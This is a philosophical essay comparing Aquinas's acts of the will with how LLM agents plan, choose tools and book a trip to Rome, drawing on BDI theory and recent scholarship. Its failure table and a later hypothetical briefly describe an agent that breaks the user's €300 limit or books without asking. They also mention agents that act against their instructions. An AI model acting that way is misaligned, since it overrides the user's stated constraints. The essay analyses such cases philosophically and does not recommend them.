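Dhanyamraju and colleagues compared their planner with an interleaved agent on 208 simulated business scenarios. The planner generally made fewer unnecessary calls to other agents. In several of the tests with 200 agents, however, the interleaved agent found more of the agents it needed and gave more complete answers. Their measure of completeness does not penalise false or irrelevant additions, so the interleaved agent's advantage in completeness may be smaller than it looks.

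### A lead model that assigns work

In the third design, an orchestrator model divides the task into parts and writes a prompt for each of several worker models, which may run at the same time. The orchestrator then combines their reports. In Anthropic's Research feature, which works roughly like this, a lead agent plans a strategy and starts several subagents, which search and revise their own queries. After receiving their findings, the lead agent may finish, revise the strategy or start more subagents. Weber places it close to the plan-first design, although it mixes planning with execution.

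For the Rome trip, one subagent could look at flights and another at trains. In Anthropic's agent software, a subagent receives none of the lead agent's earlier exchanges and sends back only its final report. The lead agent would therefore have to put the Friday deadline and the €300 limit in each subagent's prompt. If the flight subagent reported only its best option, the €340 flight would never reach the lead agent, and nothing like line 4 would appear in its log.

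In this design, each worker searches for alternatives within its own part of the problem, and the lead agent compares what they send back. But the lead agent usually chooses one way of dividing the task without comparing it with others. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers wrote that the approach suited work with many independent parts better than most coding tasks, which have fewer parts that can run in parallel. By October 2026, all four coding agents in Weber's comparison were delegating some work to subagents.

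Any of these designs can be extended to search systematically over courses of action. Andy Zhou and colleagues introduced one such method, Language Agent Tree Search, in 2023. From a given situation the model generates several possible next actions, and the system scores them, follows the most promising, and goes back to try another when a path turns out badly. The program always compares several options, whereas the ordinary loop leaves that to the model. The method needs a situation the agent can return to, such as a game, a web search or a copy of a code base. An agent could explore many routes to Rome this way, but only until it paid for one.

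### The belief-desire-intention design

Software agents are much older than language models, and one influential family of them took its structure from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. Bratman argued in a 1987 book that an intention is more than a strong desire, because it commits a person to a plan. He uses "intention" for both the end and the means a person has settled on, so his term is broader than Aquinas's *intentio*.

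On Bratman's theory, people need such commitments because they have limited time to think. On Monday the woman may want both to take the night train on Thursday and to go to a friend's dinner that evening. Once she intends to take the train, she no longer needs to weigh the dinner, but she does need to work out how to get to the station. An intention thus rules out some options and raises questions about how to carry it out. It also has to be stable without being rigid. If she checked the fares again every hour, she would waste her week, but if she ignored news of a rail strike, she would miss the wedding.

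Rao and Georgeff turned this theory into a formal model in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013, first published in 1991). They represent an agent's situation as sets of trees whose branches are possible futures. One set contains the futures the agent believes possible, a smaller set contains those it considers worth pursuing, and a still smaller set contains those it has committed to. The agent deliberates by pruning the trees.

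Their example is a politician, Phil, who sits in the House of Representatives and can stand again, run for the Senate, or retire. He knows he could retire but does not seriously consider it, so retirement is among his beliefs but not his goals. He is certain to keep his House seat if he stands, an outcome worth 200. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300 and losing the race is worth 100. If *p* is his chance of winning, the Senate race has an expected value of 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which is greater than 200 only when *p* is above one half. Phil can hold an opinion poll before he decides. His intention is the plan that comes out best, for instance to hold the poll and run for the Senate only if it goes well.

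Working programs of this kind, known as belief-desire-intention or BDI systems, use simpler data structures. Beliefs are a store of facts, such as fares and times. Desires are states the program should bring about, and its goals are the desires it actively pursues. Intentions are plans the program has adopted and is partway through. A programmer writes the library of plans in advance, usually noting when each plan applies.

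The program then runs in a cycle. It reads new events, lists the plans that fit them, selects one or more, adds them to its intentions and carries out a step. It then checks for new events and drops any intention that it has fulfilled or that has become impossible. A BDI version of the Rome agent might hold one plan for booking a train and another for booking a flight. The lost connection in line 7 would arrive as an event, and a plan for failed payments would handle it. The agent searches over alternatives by selecting among plans that already exist. The basic design does not compose new plans or predict how a plan would turn out.

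*From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) reuses this older vocabulary to describe agents built on language models, and also distinguishes the model from the software that controls the loop and runs the tools. A BDI program stores its adopted plan as a record and consults it to find the next step. In the agents that OpenAI and Fan and colleagues describe, by contrast, the plan is text in the model's context, and the next step is whatever tool call the model generates, whether or not it matches the plan.

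## The case that the stages correspond

The Rome trace and Aquinas's list run in the same order, from a goal to a completed booking. Those who hold that the stages correspond also claim that, at each stage, some component of the agent does the job Aquinas gives to the matching act.

### The six pairs

| Act | Agent component | Place in the trace | Job they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | goal setting | line 1 | fixes what the later steps are for |
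| Deliberation | plan search | lines 2–3, and again in line 5 | finds and compares ways of reaching the goal |
| Consent | filtering | line 4 | narrows the options to the acceptable ones |
| Choice | tool selection | between lines 5 and 6 | settles on one acceptable option |
| Command | the issued call | lines 6 and 8 | directs something else to carry the option out |
| Use | execution | lines 7 and 9 | puts the means to work |

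Line 2 looks out of place because a search is a tool call that the harness runs, so command and use already occur during deliberation. Aquinas allows for this, since he holds that a person can command and use her own reason before any choice.

The intention pair passes the test in the Notre Dame course notes, since line 1 leads directly to a search for means. The match is weaker on where the goal comes from. In the University of Michigan working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) observe that the people who operate today's AI systems mostly set the goals, and that the systems have latitude only over sub-goals and plans. Some older designs make this explicit. *APIA* (2021) describes a program that can start and stop its own activities, but the selection or abandonment of a goal is an outside event that causes the program to "intend" the goal or stop intending it. The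 woman might persuade a friend to want to go to Rome, but on Aquinas's account she could not put the intention in him, because his own will has to tend towards the end.

Deliberation is the closest match of the six pairs. Lines 2 to 5 at least have the form of an inquiry into means. But the booking may not depend on the comparison in line 5, which would weaken the match.

Consent corresponds only partly to the filtering of options. When a filter leaves one option, nothing remains to select, just as consent and choice merge in Aquinas when only one means will do. But line 4 records a rejection, whereas consent is the approval of what remains, and the trace shows judgment but not the affection that consent requires. This is the weakest pair because the filter reproduces only the part of consent that Aquinas would assign to reason.

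Selecting a whole action, tool and arguments together, is a better counterpart to choice than selecting a tool. If one booking tool sells both flights and trains, the model selects the same tool either way, and only the arguments distinguish the one-stop flight from the train. Even then, no line records the choice alone, because line 5 is only a comparison and line 6 is already a call. A defender of the correspondence has to say either that the choice happened unrecorded between them or that line 6 is both choice and command.

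The issued call resembles command in that it specifies what to do, goes to something that can do it, and may fail. When the connection dropped in line 7, the model reissued the call in line 8 without searching again, much as a person whose order is not received repeats it without reconsidering the decision. However, the call may lack the earlier act of will that supports a command.

The last pair raises the question of who does the using. If the harness that runs the booking code is like a builder's tools, the builder might be the model, the model and harness together, the company that runs them, or the woman who asked for the ticket.

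### A robot with an intellect and a will

At least one writer connected Aquinas's theory of action to robot design long before language models ran tools. A long study of Christian psychology, which appeared online in 2006 with no author's name on its chapters, compares Aquinas with Greek ascetic writers such as Evagrius Pontikos, a fourth-century monk. *Chapter IV -- 13* (2006) describes Aquinas's theory as an early attempt at a formal model of human action and recommends it to people who design robots. Its commentary on questions 6 to 17 includes remarks throughout on how to build a robot based on the theory.

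The design treats the powers of the soul as subsystems that exchange messages. The intellect subsystem handles logic and arithmetic. It evaluates possible goals and passes one to the will subsystem, which adopts it and sends back a request to search for means. The will subsystem also activates everything else, including the intellect and the robot's limbs. *Chapter IV -- 15* (2006) adds a desire subsystem, which responds to a low battery with something like hunger, and a temper subsystem, which responds to obstacles with something like fear, hope or bravery. Both can alter how the intellect rates a goal. A separate circuit manages the power supply, and the intellect cannot silence its warnings.

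*Chapter IV -- 17* covers most of the six acts. For deliberation, the designer writes programs that search a database of actions the robot can perform and score each one against preset criteria. For consent, the intellect sends the will the whole scored list. For choice, the will takes the item with the highest score. Given the woman's task, the intellect might send "one-stop flight, 7; night train, 9", and the will would have to take the train. In use, the will sets the limbs in motion. Command also allows the intellect to direct the will to start the intellect's own calculations, and *Chapter IV -- 17* warns the designer about endless loops between the two.

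The author gives intention no component. The author takes it to be a conscious project that includes both the end and the steps towards it, such as working in the Middle East to pay off school debts in order to enter a monastery. This is closer to Bratman's sense of the word, which the belief-desire-intention programs adopted, than to simply tending towards an end. The author does want a setting for how easily circumstances can deflect the robot from its goal, but derives it from Aquinas's remarks on enjoyment.

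Today's agents have no separate will subsystem, since the same model generates the comparison and the call, but the harness fills that role in one respect. *Chapter IV -- 14* raises the concern that the will might wait forever for the intellect to present a goal while the intellect waits for the will to set it going. It proposes a will subsystem that runs in a cycle and periodically prompts the intellect. A harness also calls the model in a cycle, though it doesn't adopt goals or rank options.

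The author also finds it hard to draw any lesson for robots from Aquinas's view that the will tends by nature towards the good, "possibly because robots are machines". The author's larger objection concerns human freedom. If the intellect presents the goal, ranks the means and issues the command, the will has nothing left to decide. If the will may depart from the ranking, it does so without having deliberated, in what the author calls an "existential leap". This is easy to settle for a robot, because a will that overrode the scores would only be adding criteria that the scores left out. For a person, the author objects, the same answer leaves no place for the one who chooses. The author also doubts that anyone separately consents to every workable option before picking one.

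The author rates the resulting design more highly for robots than for human beings, which is awkward support for the correspondence. If the author is right, an agent could match Aquinas's scheme closely because the scheme is too mechanical to describe us. But the scheme looks mechanical partly because of how the author reads it. Aquinas says that it is the human being who commands and chooses, by means of intellect and will, and a design with two modules passing messages leaves that out from the start.

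### Doing the work and performing the act

The pairs so far show a likeness, but a defender needs a further argument to show that an agent really deliberates and chooses. Aquinas distinguishes the acts largely by what each contributes to an action. Deliberation finds the means, choice settles on one, and command puts it into action. If making that contribution is all it takes to perform the act, then anything that makes it performs the act, whether it is built of neurons or software. Parts of the agent make these contributions, so the agent deliberates and chooses in the ordinary sense of the words.

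Nearly all the disagreement is over whether anything that makes a stage's contribution to an act counts as that stage. A lock is defined by what it does, so anything that keeps a door shut until the right key turns is a lock, whatever it is made of. But if a machine prints a woman's signature on a cheque, she has not signed it, even though the mark may be the same and the bank may pay out the same money. Defenders of the correspondence think choice is like a lock in this respect, while their opponents think it is like signing and point out that Aquinas defines choice as an act of the will.

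A defender can reply that Aquinas himself stretches such terms. According to *Chapter IV -- 14*, he allows that animals act voluntarily in an imperfect sense, although they have no will, because they perceive what they are moving towards. A word that properly belongs to rational beings can therefore apply in a reduced sense where enough of the pattern is present. This gives limited support, because the reduced sense depends on wanting, as when the dog on the platform wants the sandwich. An agent would need something that plays the same part, and the goal in line 1 is a doubtful candidate because the woman supplied it.

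Several writers on AI ascribe goals or agency on functional grounds, without mentioning Aquinas. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) traces one version of this approach to the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who held that an observer can ascribe knowledge and goals to a system to explain its behaviour without knowing what mechanism produces it. On that view, saying that the agent "wants" to get the woman to Rome is a good way to predict line 8. That view is too weak to support the table, which pairs each act with a component and so describes what happens inside the agent. The same paper also describes a stronger version, in which a designer builds knowledge and goals into the system and they drive its behaviour.

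Others look for intention in behaviour over time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts an agent as committed to a goal if a numerical measure, the intention quotient, stays high from some point on and drops sharply only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or can no longer reach it. This follows Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's older definition of intention in terms of persistent goals. By that standard, an agent shows commitment if it tries again after a lost connection and stops once the ticket exists, but not if it gives up at line 7.

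Chai and Railton give the fullest recent account. They list seven capacities:

- representing the surroundings, the system's own state and its possible behaviours
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- attaching expected values to the available behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour
- planning over time and monitoring the plan
- learning from the gap between what the system expected and what happened
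- doing all of this more or less without outside control

They argue that together these capacities form a "functional kind", meaning that a system whose parts have them can pursue a goal over time and as circumstances change. On their view, agency comes in degrees and in different profiles, and they see little reason to deny a modest share of it to a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle, or to a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust. In one of their examples, which is close to the Rome case, someone asks an agent to buy a cinema ticket for a given evening, and without further instruction it checks the showings and reviews, takes the person's tastes into account and pays. They do not think agency requires an inner life. On their view, chatbots have no consciousness or unified self, and neither do corporations, which still pursue goals and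 answer for their conduct.

This supports the idea that function is enough for agency, but it gives little support to the six stages. Chai and Railton treat selecting and starting a behaviour as a single capacity, where Aquinas has choice, command and use. They also have no counterpart to consent, and they include learning, which Aquinas's list does not. A functional account can be right about agents without dividing their capacities as Aquinas does. Their threshold for agency is also much lower than his for a human act. Löwe, in *Thomas Aquinas on the Metaphysics of the Human Act*, points out that for Aquinas a human act is an intentional action that is also free. Even if the functional argument succeeds, it shows only that an agent acts intentionally, not that it acts freely.

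### Whether the mapping is too easy

A sceptic could accept every row of the table and still find the match unremarkable, because six loosely described acts can always be paired afterwards with parts of a program that has many. The acts can also be paired with the work of a restaurant kitchen, where the order comes in, the cook thinks of ways to make the dish, rules out those with missing ingredients, picks one and calls it out, and a junior cooks it.

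*Chapter IV -- 16* (2006) describes the ascetic writers' stages of temptation, in which an image appears in the mind and the person dwells on it, consents to the sin, deliberates about how to commit it, and acts. In this rival order, consent comes before deliberation because it concerns whether to do the thing at all. Agents fit this order too. If the woman asked the agent to pay with a stolen card, it might refuse before running any search, and if it accepted, it would then search for ways to do it. Since agents fit both orders, their fit with Aquinas's is weak evidence that the stages correspond.

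Ferreira similarly argues that a system can have a model, memory, tools, planning and goals and still not be an agent in the stronger sense, because that depends on how the parts are organized. A planner may produce sequences of actions without grasping their significance. By this argument, the six matching components in the table prove little unless each depends on the ones before it in the way Aquinas describes.

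The mapping needs to predict something. If an agent's work divides into the stages Aquinas describes, its failures should fall into kinds that match those stages, and each kind should respond to a different fix.

| Act that fails | What goes wrong in the Rome task | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | a summary of a long history drops the €300 limit, and the agent books the direct flight | restore the limit |
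| Deliberation | the agent never looks at trains | search again |
| Consent | the agent has the limit and the fares in its context, and still counts €340 as acceptable | check the options against the limit |
| Choice | the agent notes that the train is the better of two acceptable options and takes the flight | redo the selection |
| Command | the agent settles on the train and ends its run without a call | prompt it to issue the call |
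| Use | the call goes out and the connection drops | repeat the call |

The intention and consent failures end in the same €340 booking, so someone who saw only the ticket could not tell them apart. This is why the division would be useful if it were real. An engineer could test the prediction by collecting failed runs, having people assign each one to a row, making only the repair in that row, and restarting the agent from that point. If the assigned repair worked no better than one picked at random from the table, the division would not help engineers choose repairs.

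Some evidence supports the correspondence. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a stored plan helped the weaker models mainly by keeping their runs going until they attempted a change, which suggests that an agent can finish its inquiry and still end its run without acting. That fits the command row, but it also fits an agent that never finished deliberating. The 2006 author, reading Aquinas's article on why deliberation must come to an end, warned designers that the search for means has to stop within a reasonable time. Developers now limit an agent's rounds of tool use for much the same reason. The warning came years before these agents, so the parallel was not constructed afterwards, although any programmer would have given the same warning without reading Aquinas.

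Most of the table has the same difficulty, since a sensible checklist for buying anything would predict the same six failures. The table also leaves out some failures. If the model generates a fare that no search returned, the error lies in a premise of the deliberation, not in any of the six acts.

A better test would use a claim more particular to Aquinas, such as that deliberation never concerns the end. Suppose the one-stop flight and the night train have both sold out, and only the €340 flight is left. The limit is part of what the woman asked for, so on the mapping the agent should report that it has found no way to do the task, or ask her what to do. If it books the flight without asking, it has adjusted the end to suit the means. A person might do the same, and Aquinas can explain this by saying that she has turned to a further end, the wedding, and that the budget was only a means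 to a sensible trip. But the agent's instructions mentioned a city, a deadline and a limit, and no wedding. A defender of the mapping would have to say what further end the agent had, or give up the first row of the table.

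## The case that an AI can deliberate but not command

The claim that all six stages correspond requires the agent to have an end of its own. On a more modest view, the end belongs to the woman who wants to be in Rome. An AI can take part in her deliberation by finding and comparing ways to get there, but she has to give the command to take one of them.

Peirats and Arteaga (2026) give the fullest recent statement of this view in *Verdad, prudencia y mediación técnica*, published in the theology journal *Estudios Eclesiásticos*. They start from Aquinas's distinction between *ratio*, the mind's movement from one point to the next, and *intellectus*, its direct grasp of a truth such as a first principle. They describe AI as an overdeveloped *ratio* with no *intellectus* and no will. Deliberation consists largely of moving from one point to the next, so they think AI has most to offer there.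 A person still has to hold the end from which deliberation starts.

### The three acts of prudence

Peirats and Arteaga take their stages from Aquinas's treatment of prudence in the Second Part of the Second Part of the *Summa* (II-II), not from the six acts. Prudence in this sense is the virtue of reasoning well about what to do and putting the result into action, and it has little to do with playing safe. In question 47, article 8, Aquinas gives it three acts: deliberation, judgment and command. All three belong to reason, so the list leaves out the will's own acts, such as choice and use. Love (2019), in *Aquinas's ‘Integral Parts of Prudence’ as a Resource for Human Formation*, connects the two lists by treating judgment and choice as the form and matter of one act, and command and use as the form and matter of another.

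Aquinas ranks command highest because it is closest to action, and he supports this by contrasting prudence with craft. On his reasoning, a potter who cracks a pot on purpose may be a better potter than one who cracks it by mistake, since his judgment about pots is sound. But a person who sees what she ought to do and deliberately does something else fails in command, and Aquinas thinks this is more imprudent than an honest misjudgment.

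In New Advent's *Question 51. The virtues which are connected with prudence*, Aquinas calls good deliberation *eubulia*, good judgment by the common rules *synesis*, and good judgment in cases those rules don't cover *gnome*. Prudence itself perfects command. He separates these virtues because people can have one ability without another; many who deliberate well, for example, lack the sense to judge well. This gives some support to the middle view, that an AI can deliberate but not command. If a person can have one of these abilities without the others, it is not strange to divide the work between a person and a machine.

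| Act | Virtue | What Peirats and Arteaga grant to AI | What they deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | *eubulia* | a fast search through more data than a person could review | patient inquiry directed to a good end |
| Judgment | *synesis* and *gnome* | superhuman skill with standard cases | the ability to recognise an exception |
| Command | prudence | the running of automated processes | command itself, for want of a will |

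### Deliberation or quick conjecture

Peirats and Arteaga say that AI's contribution resembles *eustochia*, a happy conjecture about the right means, made without working through the reasons. A person exercising *eubulia*, by contrast, takes time, attends to the particular circumstances, and seeks a good end by honest means. Peirats and Arteaga write that AI finds the best route to a wicked end as efficiently as to a noble one.

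The textual support for this contrast is weaker than it looks. The reply cited for it, in question 51, explains why sinners lack good deliberation and does not mention *eustochia*. The contrast comes from an objector in question 49, in the article *Whether shrewdness is part of prudence?* The objector argues that happy conjecture is "unreasoning and rapid" while counsel should be slow, so shrewdness, a kind of happy conjecture, cannot be a part of prudence. Aquinas disagrees. His answer (in Latin and English at aquinas.cc) counts shrewdness as a part of prudence, in a sense broad enough to include happy conjecture generally. Love adds that shrewdness matters when someone has to act quickly. Speed alone therefore does not prevent an AI from deliberating well.

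"Conjecture" also describes the Rome agent poorly, because the word better suits a chatbot that answers in one go than an agent that works through many rounds of search.

The remaining point, about good ends, concerns virtue. Aquinas denies only that people who rob in order to give alms deliberate well. An AI could likewise lack *eubulia*, the virtue of deliberating well, and still deliberate, unless something else prevented it. In New Advent's *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, he also holds that an art does not require a right appetite, and he includes arts such as navigation, where people have to deliberate. Getting someone to Rome by Friday noon for under €300 is much more like navigation than a moral decision.

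Peirats and Arteaga are more guarded than the claim that AI can deliberate. Their subsection on the topic has "the illusion of deliberation" in its title, and one of their tables assigns deliberation to the human and the AI together. In their model the woman deliberates, and the agent shows her more means than she would have found alone. Others deny that the agent's part is deliberation in any sense.

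### Common rules and exceptions

In one table, Peirats and Arteaga credit AI with superhuman *synesis* because training on recurring patterns makes it very good at diagnosing standard situations. Yet the same table assigns practical judgment and command to the human alone. Perhaps they mean that the AI's verdict on a standard case only informs the person's judgment, but they do not explain how the two claims fit together.

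Peirats and Arteaga's main claim about judgment is that AI cannot recognize exceptions. In Aquinas's example, you should normally return money that someone has left with you, but it would be wrong to return it to an enemy of your country. *Gnome* is the ability to see this by appealing to a higher principle than the common rule. Peirats and Arteaga take models' trouble with what engineers call out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in training, as empirical proof that AI lacks *gnome*, though they cite no experiment.

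But an exception to a rule need not be unusual in the training data. Plato discussed whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad, and that example will have appeared many times in a language model's training data. A current chatbot, asked about the enemy's deposit, would be unlikely to recommend handing the money back. Conversely, a fare quoted in an obscure currency may be unlike anything in the training data, but the ordinary rule about staying under €300 still applies.

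Their own example is a charity whose AI system advises against helping a family because financial records indicate an 80% chance of failure. The manager treats this as a warning, meets the family, discovers that neighbours are supporting them, and grants the aid. The manager does well, but the decisive difference is that he learned a fact the system did not have. A program that scores financial records has no input for that fact. A language model could take it into account if someone typed it in, but someone would still have to find it out first.

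A fairer test would give the model all the facts and vary only whether the rule should hold. Suppose a travel company instructs its agent to send a customer's itinerary to anyone on her family account who asks. In one run, her brother, who is meeting her at the station, asks for it. In another, her estranged husband asks, and she has mentioned earlier in the conversation that a court has ordered him to stay away from her. An agent that sends the itinerary to both is following the rule blindly, and one that refuses both is just being cautious. Only an agent that tells the two cases apart, over many such pairs that cannot have been in its training data, would be doing what *gnome* does.

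Aquinas also says that only divine providence can consider everything that happens outside the common course, though the most discerning people can judge more of it than others can. If human *gnome* is limited too, a gap between people and machines in judging exceptions might shrink as models improve, so it is weak support for a permanent boundary. The claim about command does not depend on this gap, because it rests on the will.

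### Why the command stays with a person

Command presupposes choice, which is an act of the will, and Peirats and Arteaga hold that a machine has no will. They add that a machine neither takes responsibility for an act nor suffers the consequences. People answer for what they do because their actions affect their own lives. If the agent books the wrong train, it loses nothing when the woman misses the wedding.

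Aquinas's text supports the step from the will to command. In question 47 he holds that applying reason to action, which is the point of prudence, is an act of the will. In question 17 he denies command to animals, whose case is the reverse of the agent's. An animal has appetites and an impulse to act but no reason to direct itself, whereas an agent produces something that looks like direction but, on this view, has no appetite behind it.

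An obvious objection to the middle view is that the will also starts deliberation, so if the lack of a will rules out command, it seems to rule out deliberation too. The best reply is that one person's will can start an inquiry that others help to carry out. When the woman calls a friend who has taken the night train, the friend's information is useful whatever the friend wants. A command depends more closely on the will, since it puts into effect a choice someone has made. A messenger can pass on an order without making any choice, but then the order belongs to the sender.

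Peirats and Arteaga also rely on *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture. It quotes Pope Francis as saying that the machine "makes a technical choice among several possibilities" based on set criteria or statistical inference, whereas human beings "not only choose, but in their hearts are capable of deciding." Francis uses the word "choose" differently from Aquinas, whose "choice" belongs with what Francis calls deciding. A machine's "technical choice" is a selection, and an example would be the line in the trace where the agent settles on the train.

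The note and the article differ on delegation. According to the Vatican, AI systems pursue goals assigned by humans, sometimes along paths that humans cannot reconstruct, and the people who use them are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". Peirats and Arteaga call delegating command to an autonomous system an abdication, which leaves the act an orphan with no responsible subject. But if the user remains responsible, the act does have a responsible subject. And if people cannot transfer command to a machine, they cannot abdicate it that way. The claim makes better sense as a rule that people should not let anything happen that no person has commanded. Peirats and Arteaga find a legal version of this rule in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which calls for human oversight, including the power to override a system. They warn that a person who approves every suggestion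 for fear of contradicting the statistics is present but not really deciding.

### The run as part of the user's act

Aquinas gives a stronger argument for the middle view than any that Peirats and Arteaga use. In question 17, article 4 (New Advent's edition), he asks whether a command and the act it commands are one act or two. He answers that they are one human act, in the way that a human being is one thing with parts, whereas a heap of stones is one only by arrangement. The command is the form and the commanded act is the matter, because the lower power acts in virtue of the higher power that moves it. More generally, he holds that the first mover's act is like a form in relation to the act of its instrument. He also considers reasons to count two acts, including that different powers perform them and that a person can give a command that nothing follows.

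When the woman tells herself to walk to the station, her command and her walking are one act. The command makes the walking part of a journey to a wedding rather than an evening stroll. If the agent is her instrument, then her request to book whatever is best is the form of the act, and everything the agent does from line 1 to line 9 is the matter. The trace then records part of her single human act, and the calls in lines 6 and 8 need no will in the agent because they carry out her will.

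She can then perform all six of Aquinas's acts herself. She intends to get to Rome, considers whether to search for herself or ask the agent, finds both acceptable, chooses the agent, tells herself to write the request, and types it. Her chosen means is to have the agent arrange the trip.

This changes the place of the agent's search. Peirats and Arteaga describe an AI that informs a decision the human has not yet made, which would fit an agent that stopped after line 5 and showed the woman the fares. An agent that goes on to book is searching after the command, as part of carrying it out. Aquinas allows for commanded inquiry, but then the boundary lies between the woman's request and everything that follows it, rather than between deliberation and command within the trace.

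### Steps the user never considered

The trouble with this reading is that the woman never considered most of the steps. She sent her request before she knew that a one-stop flight existed, never compared that flight with the train, and did not know that the connection had dropped. If her will moves only towards what her reason has presented to it, these steps seem to fall outside her act.

Some of these steps are harmless. Filling in the passenger's name has a fixed method and needs no deliberation, and repeating a call that failed before payment is similar. Selecting the train over the flight is different, because nothing fixed it in advance. When she planned the trip, she made this choice herself. If the agent cannot choose and she never considered the options, it seems that nobody chose the train.

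A defender of the middle view can accept this. Two friends who toss a coin to decide between films choose to abide by the toss. Neither chooses the film, but going to the cinema is still entirely their own act. The woman likewise chose a way of settling the matter, and the train is the result. This defence works as long as she would be content with any result that fits her request, which is close to what Aquinas means by consent. It works less well as the range of results widens. A €160 train with a five-hour wait on a platform at night might fit every word of her request, and she could still fairly object that she never agreed to that.

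Aquinas describes something similar within a person in question 17, article 7, where he says that a feeling can arise suddenly without reason's command, although reason could have prevented it by foreseeing it. A reasonable counterpart would be an accidental second ticket, bought when the agent repeats the call after an unclear error. She did not command the purchase, but she could have prevented it by allowing only one. The Vatican's words about delegated power would still cover it, so she can be responsible for more than she commanded. Agents that act against their instructions are harder to reconcile with the idea that the whole run is her act.

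Love also points out that obstacles can arise between deciding and acting, so command may need what Aquinas calls circumspection (attention to circumstances) and caution (avoidance of foreseeable harm). In the trace, the obstacle arose at line 7, when the woman was not there to attend to it. The agent therefore did some of the work that Aquinas expects of a person who commands, even if the agent did not itself command.

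Developers can narrow the gap by requiring her approval before line 6. When she sees the three fares, prefers the train and says yes, the middle view describes what happens quite well. But Peirats and Arteaga worry that people who hand over their judgment lose the ability to judge, as drivers who rely on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. They would rather the AI act as an opponent that forces a person to sharpen her own reasons. By her fortieth booking, the woman may approve without reading the fares, and the log would look the same as if she had weighed them.

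## The case that only the outward order is copied

Peirats and Arteaga credit an AI with some of the work of reason but none of the work of the will. Aquinas's account makes that combination hard to defend. In question 6, in the translation at the online library CCEL, he says that a person is master of her actions because she can deliberate about them. Because deliberating reason is open to opposites, such as taking the train and not taking it, the will can incline to either. A being that really deliberated could therefore also choose. In Peirats and Arteaga's model the woman deliberates, so the agent's own search must be something other than deliberation.

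On the outward-order view, no stage in the Rome trace is the act that Aquinas describes. The trace goes from a goal to a comparison to a booking because human plans follow that order. Similarly, Aquinas thought that animals often behave as if they had planned, though they never plan.

### Five questions about animals

In separate articles, Aquinas asks whether "irrational animals" have intention, choice, consent, use and command. He answers no each time, with a qualification about intention. He has no such article on deliberation, though an argument in the article on consent assumes that animals do not deliberate. His reasons differ from act to act, and some fit an AI agent better than others.

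In question 12, Aquinas says that to intend is to tend towards something, and that both a mover and the thing it moves do this. An arrow tends towards a target because an archer shot it, and a dog tends towards food because instinct moves it. In this weaker sense, animals intend an end. In the proper sense, to intend an end is to order a movement towards it, which takes reason.

An AI agent intends in the weaker sense, since the woman's request directs it towards a booking. Aquinas could therefore accept an engineer's remark that the agent "is trying to" get her to Rome. Line 1 of the trace shows only this weaker kind of intending, because the goal in that line came from her.

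In New Advent's *Question 15. Consent*, Aquinas says that a stick can touch a stone, but only someone with the power to move the stick can apply it to the stone. An animal's appetite moves, but the animal has no command over that movement and cannot apply it or hold it back. A person who acts out of anger could have refused to follow the anger. An agent's refusal to pay with a stolen card does not show that it has the same power, since a vending machine also rejects foreign coins, and developers train models to decline some requests just as they train them to carry out others.

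An objector in the same article argues that if animals did not consent, they would never complete an act, since consent comes before the act. Aquinas replies that this does not follow when an effect can have more than one cause. Fire hardens bricks and cold hardens water, so removing heat does not end all hardening. An animal's act can likewise come from impulse instead of consent. The outward-order view relies heavily on this kind of reply. The woman's planning and the agent's run both end in a €160 ticket for the night train, and the same result can have different causes.

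An article in New Advent's *Question 13. Choice* considers a sheep that eats one grass and refuses another. The sheep seems to prefer one grass to the other, which would make this a choice. Aquinas answers that its appetite is naturally fixed on one particular thing, so it goes to that grass as fire goes up. The human will is fixed only on the good in general. In article 6 he traces this openness to reason, which can find something good and something lacking in any particular thing short of perfect happiness. The woman can see the night train as €50 saved or as a bad night's sleep. Unlike a sheep, a language model can generate both descriptions, but on the outward-order view, that is not the same as seeing the train as good.

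In New Advent's *Question 16. Use*, Aquinas says that only a being that knows how to refer one thing to another can use anything. A bull strikes with its horns by instinct, without knowing how horns are related to striking. An AI agent appears to do much better than the bull, because its context describes what each tool is for and its reasoning text may give a reason for calling one. The dispute is over whether that text expresses knowledge of how the tool is related to its purpose.

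An animal has an impulse to act but gives no command. In question 17 of the *Summa* (New Advent's edition), Aquinas explains that its body could obey, but its soul cannot direct. One part of the animal only moves another. Someone who holds the outward-order view will describe the model and the harness in the same way, with line 6 setting the booking code running as one gear turns another.

These arguments need adjusting before they apply to agents. Aquinas allows that animals enjoy things, because resting in something desired does not require relating it to anything else, and he says that use takes more understanding than enjoyment does. An agent easily relates means to ends but, as far as anyone can tell, enjoys nothing. Aquinas could also take for granted that animals lack reason and infer that they lack a will, but whether agents lack reason is in dispute.

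### The hound, the arrow and the clock

The best objection in these articles concerns a hunting dog, an example already old in Aquinas's time. A hound chasing a stag comes to a place where the stag could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs the first two, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned that the stag must have gone that way because it took neither of the others. An engineer who found the same pattern in an agent's log, two checks followed by an unchecked conclusion, would probably call it reasoning.

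Aquinas replies that a mover's power shows in the movement of whatever it moves. An arrow flies straight at the target as though it had reason to direct it, but the reason belongs to the archer. The same order appears in clocks and all other human devices. Natural things, he says, are related to God's art as artificial things are to human art. The hound's cleverness is therefore evidence of its maker's reason, as a clock's accuracy is evidence of the clockmaker's. People call some animals prudent, but he says animals do not reason or choose.

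Aquinas uses the clock to explain the hound. He does not argue that clocks lack reason, since nobody he was answering thought otherwise. Because people build AI agents, this passage applies to them more directly than anything else in the five articles, but it assumes that artifacts lack reason, which people now dispute.

The arrow also appears in question 1, titled *Man's Ultimate End* in one translation. There Aquinas says that every agent, meaning anything that acts, tends towards some end, since otherwise it would not do one thing rather than another. Beings with reason move themselves towards their ends because they are masters of their acts, while other things go towards an end because something else directs them. Neither a dog nor a stone has the concept of an end, so neither can order anything to one.

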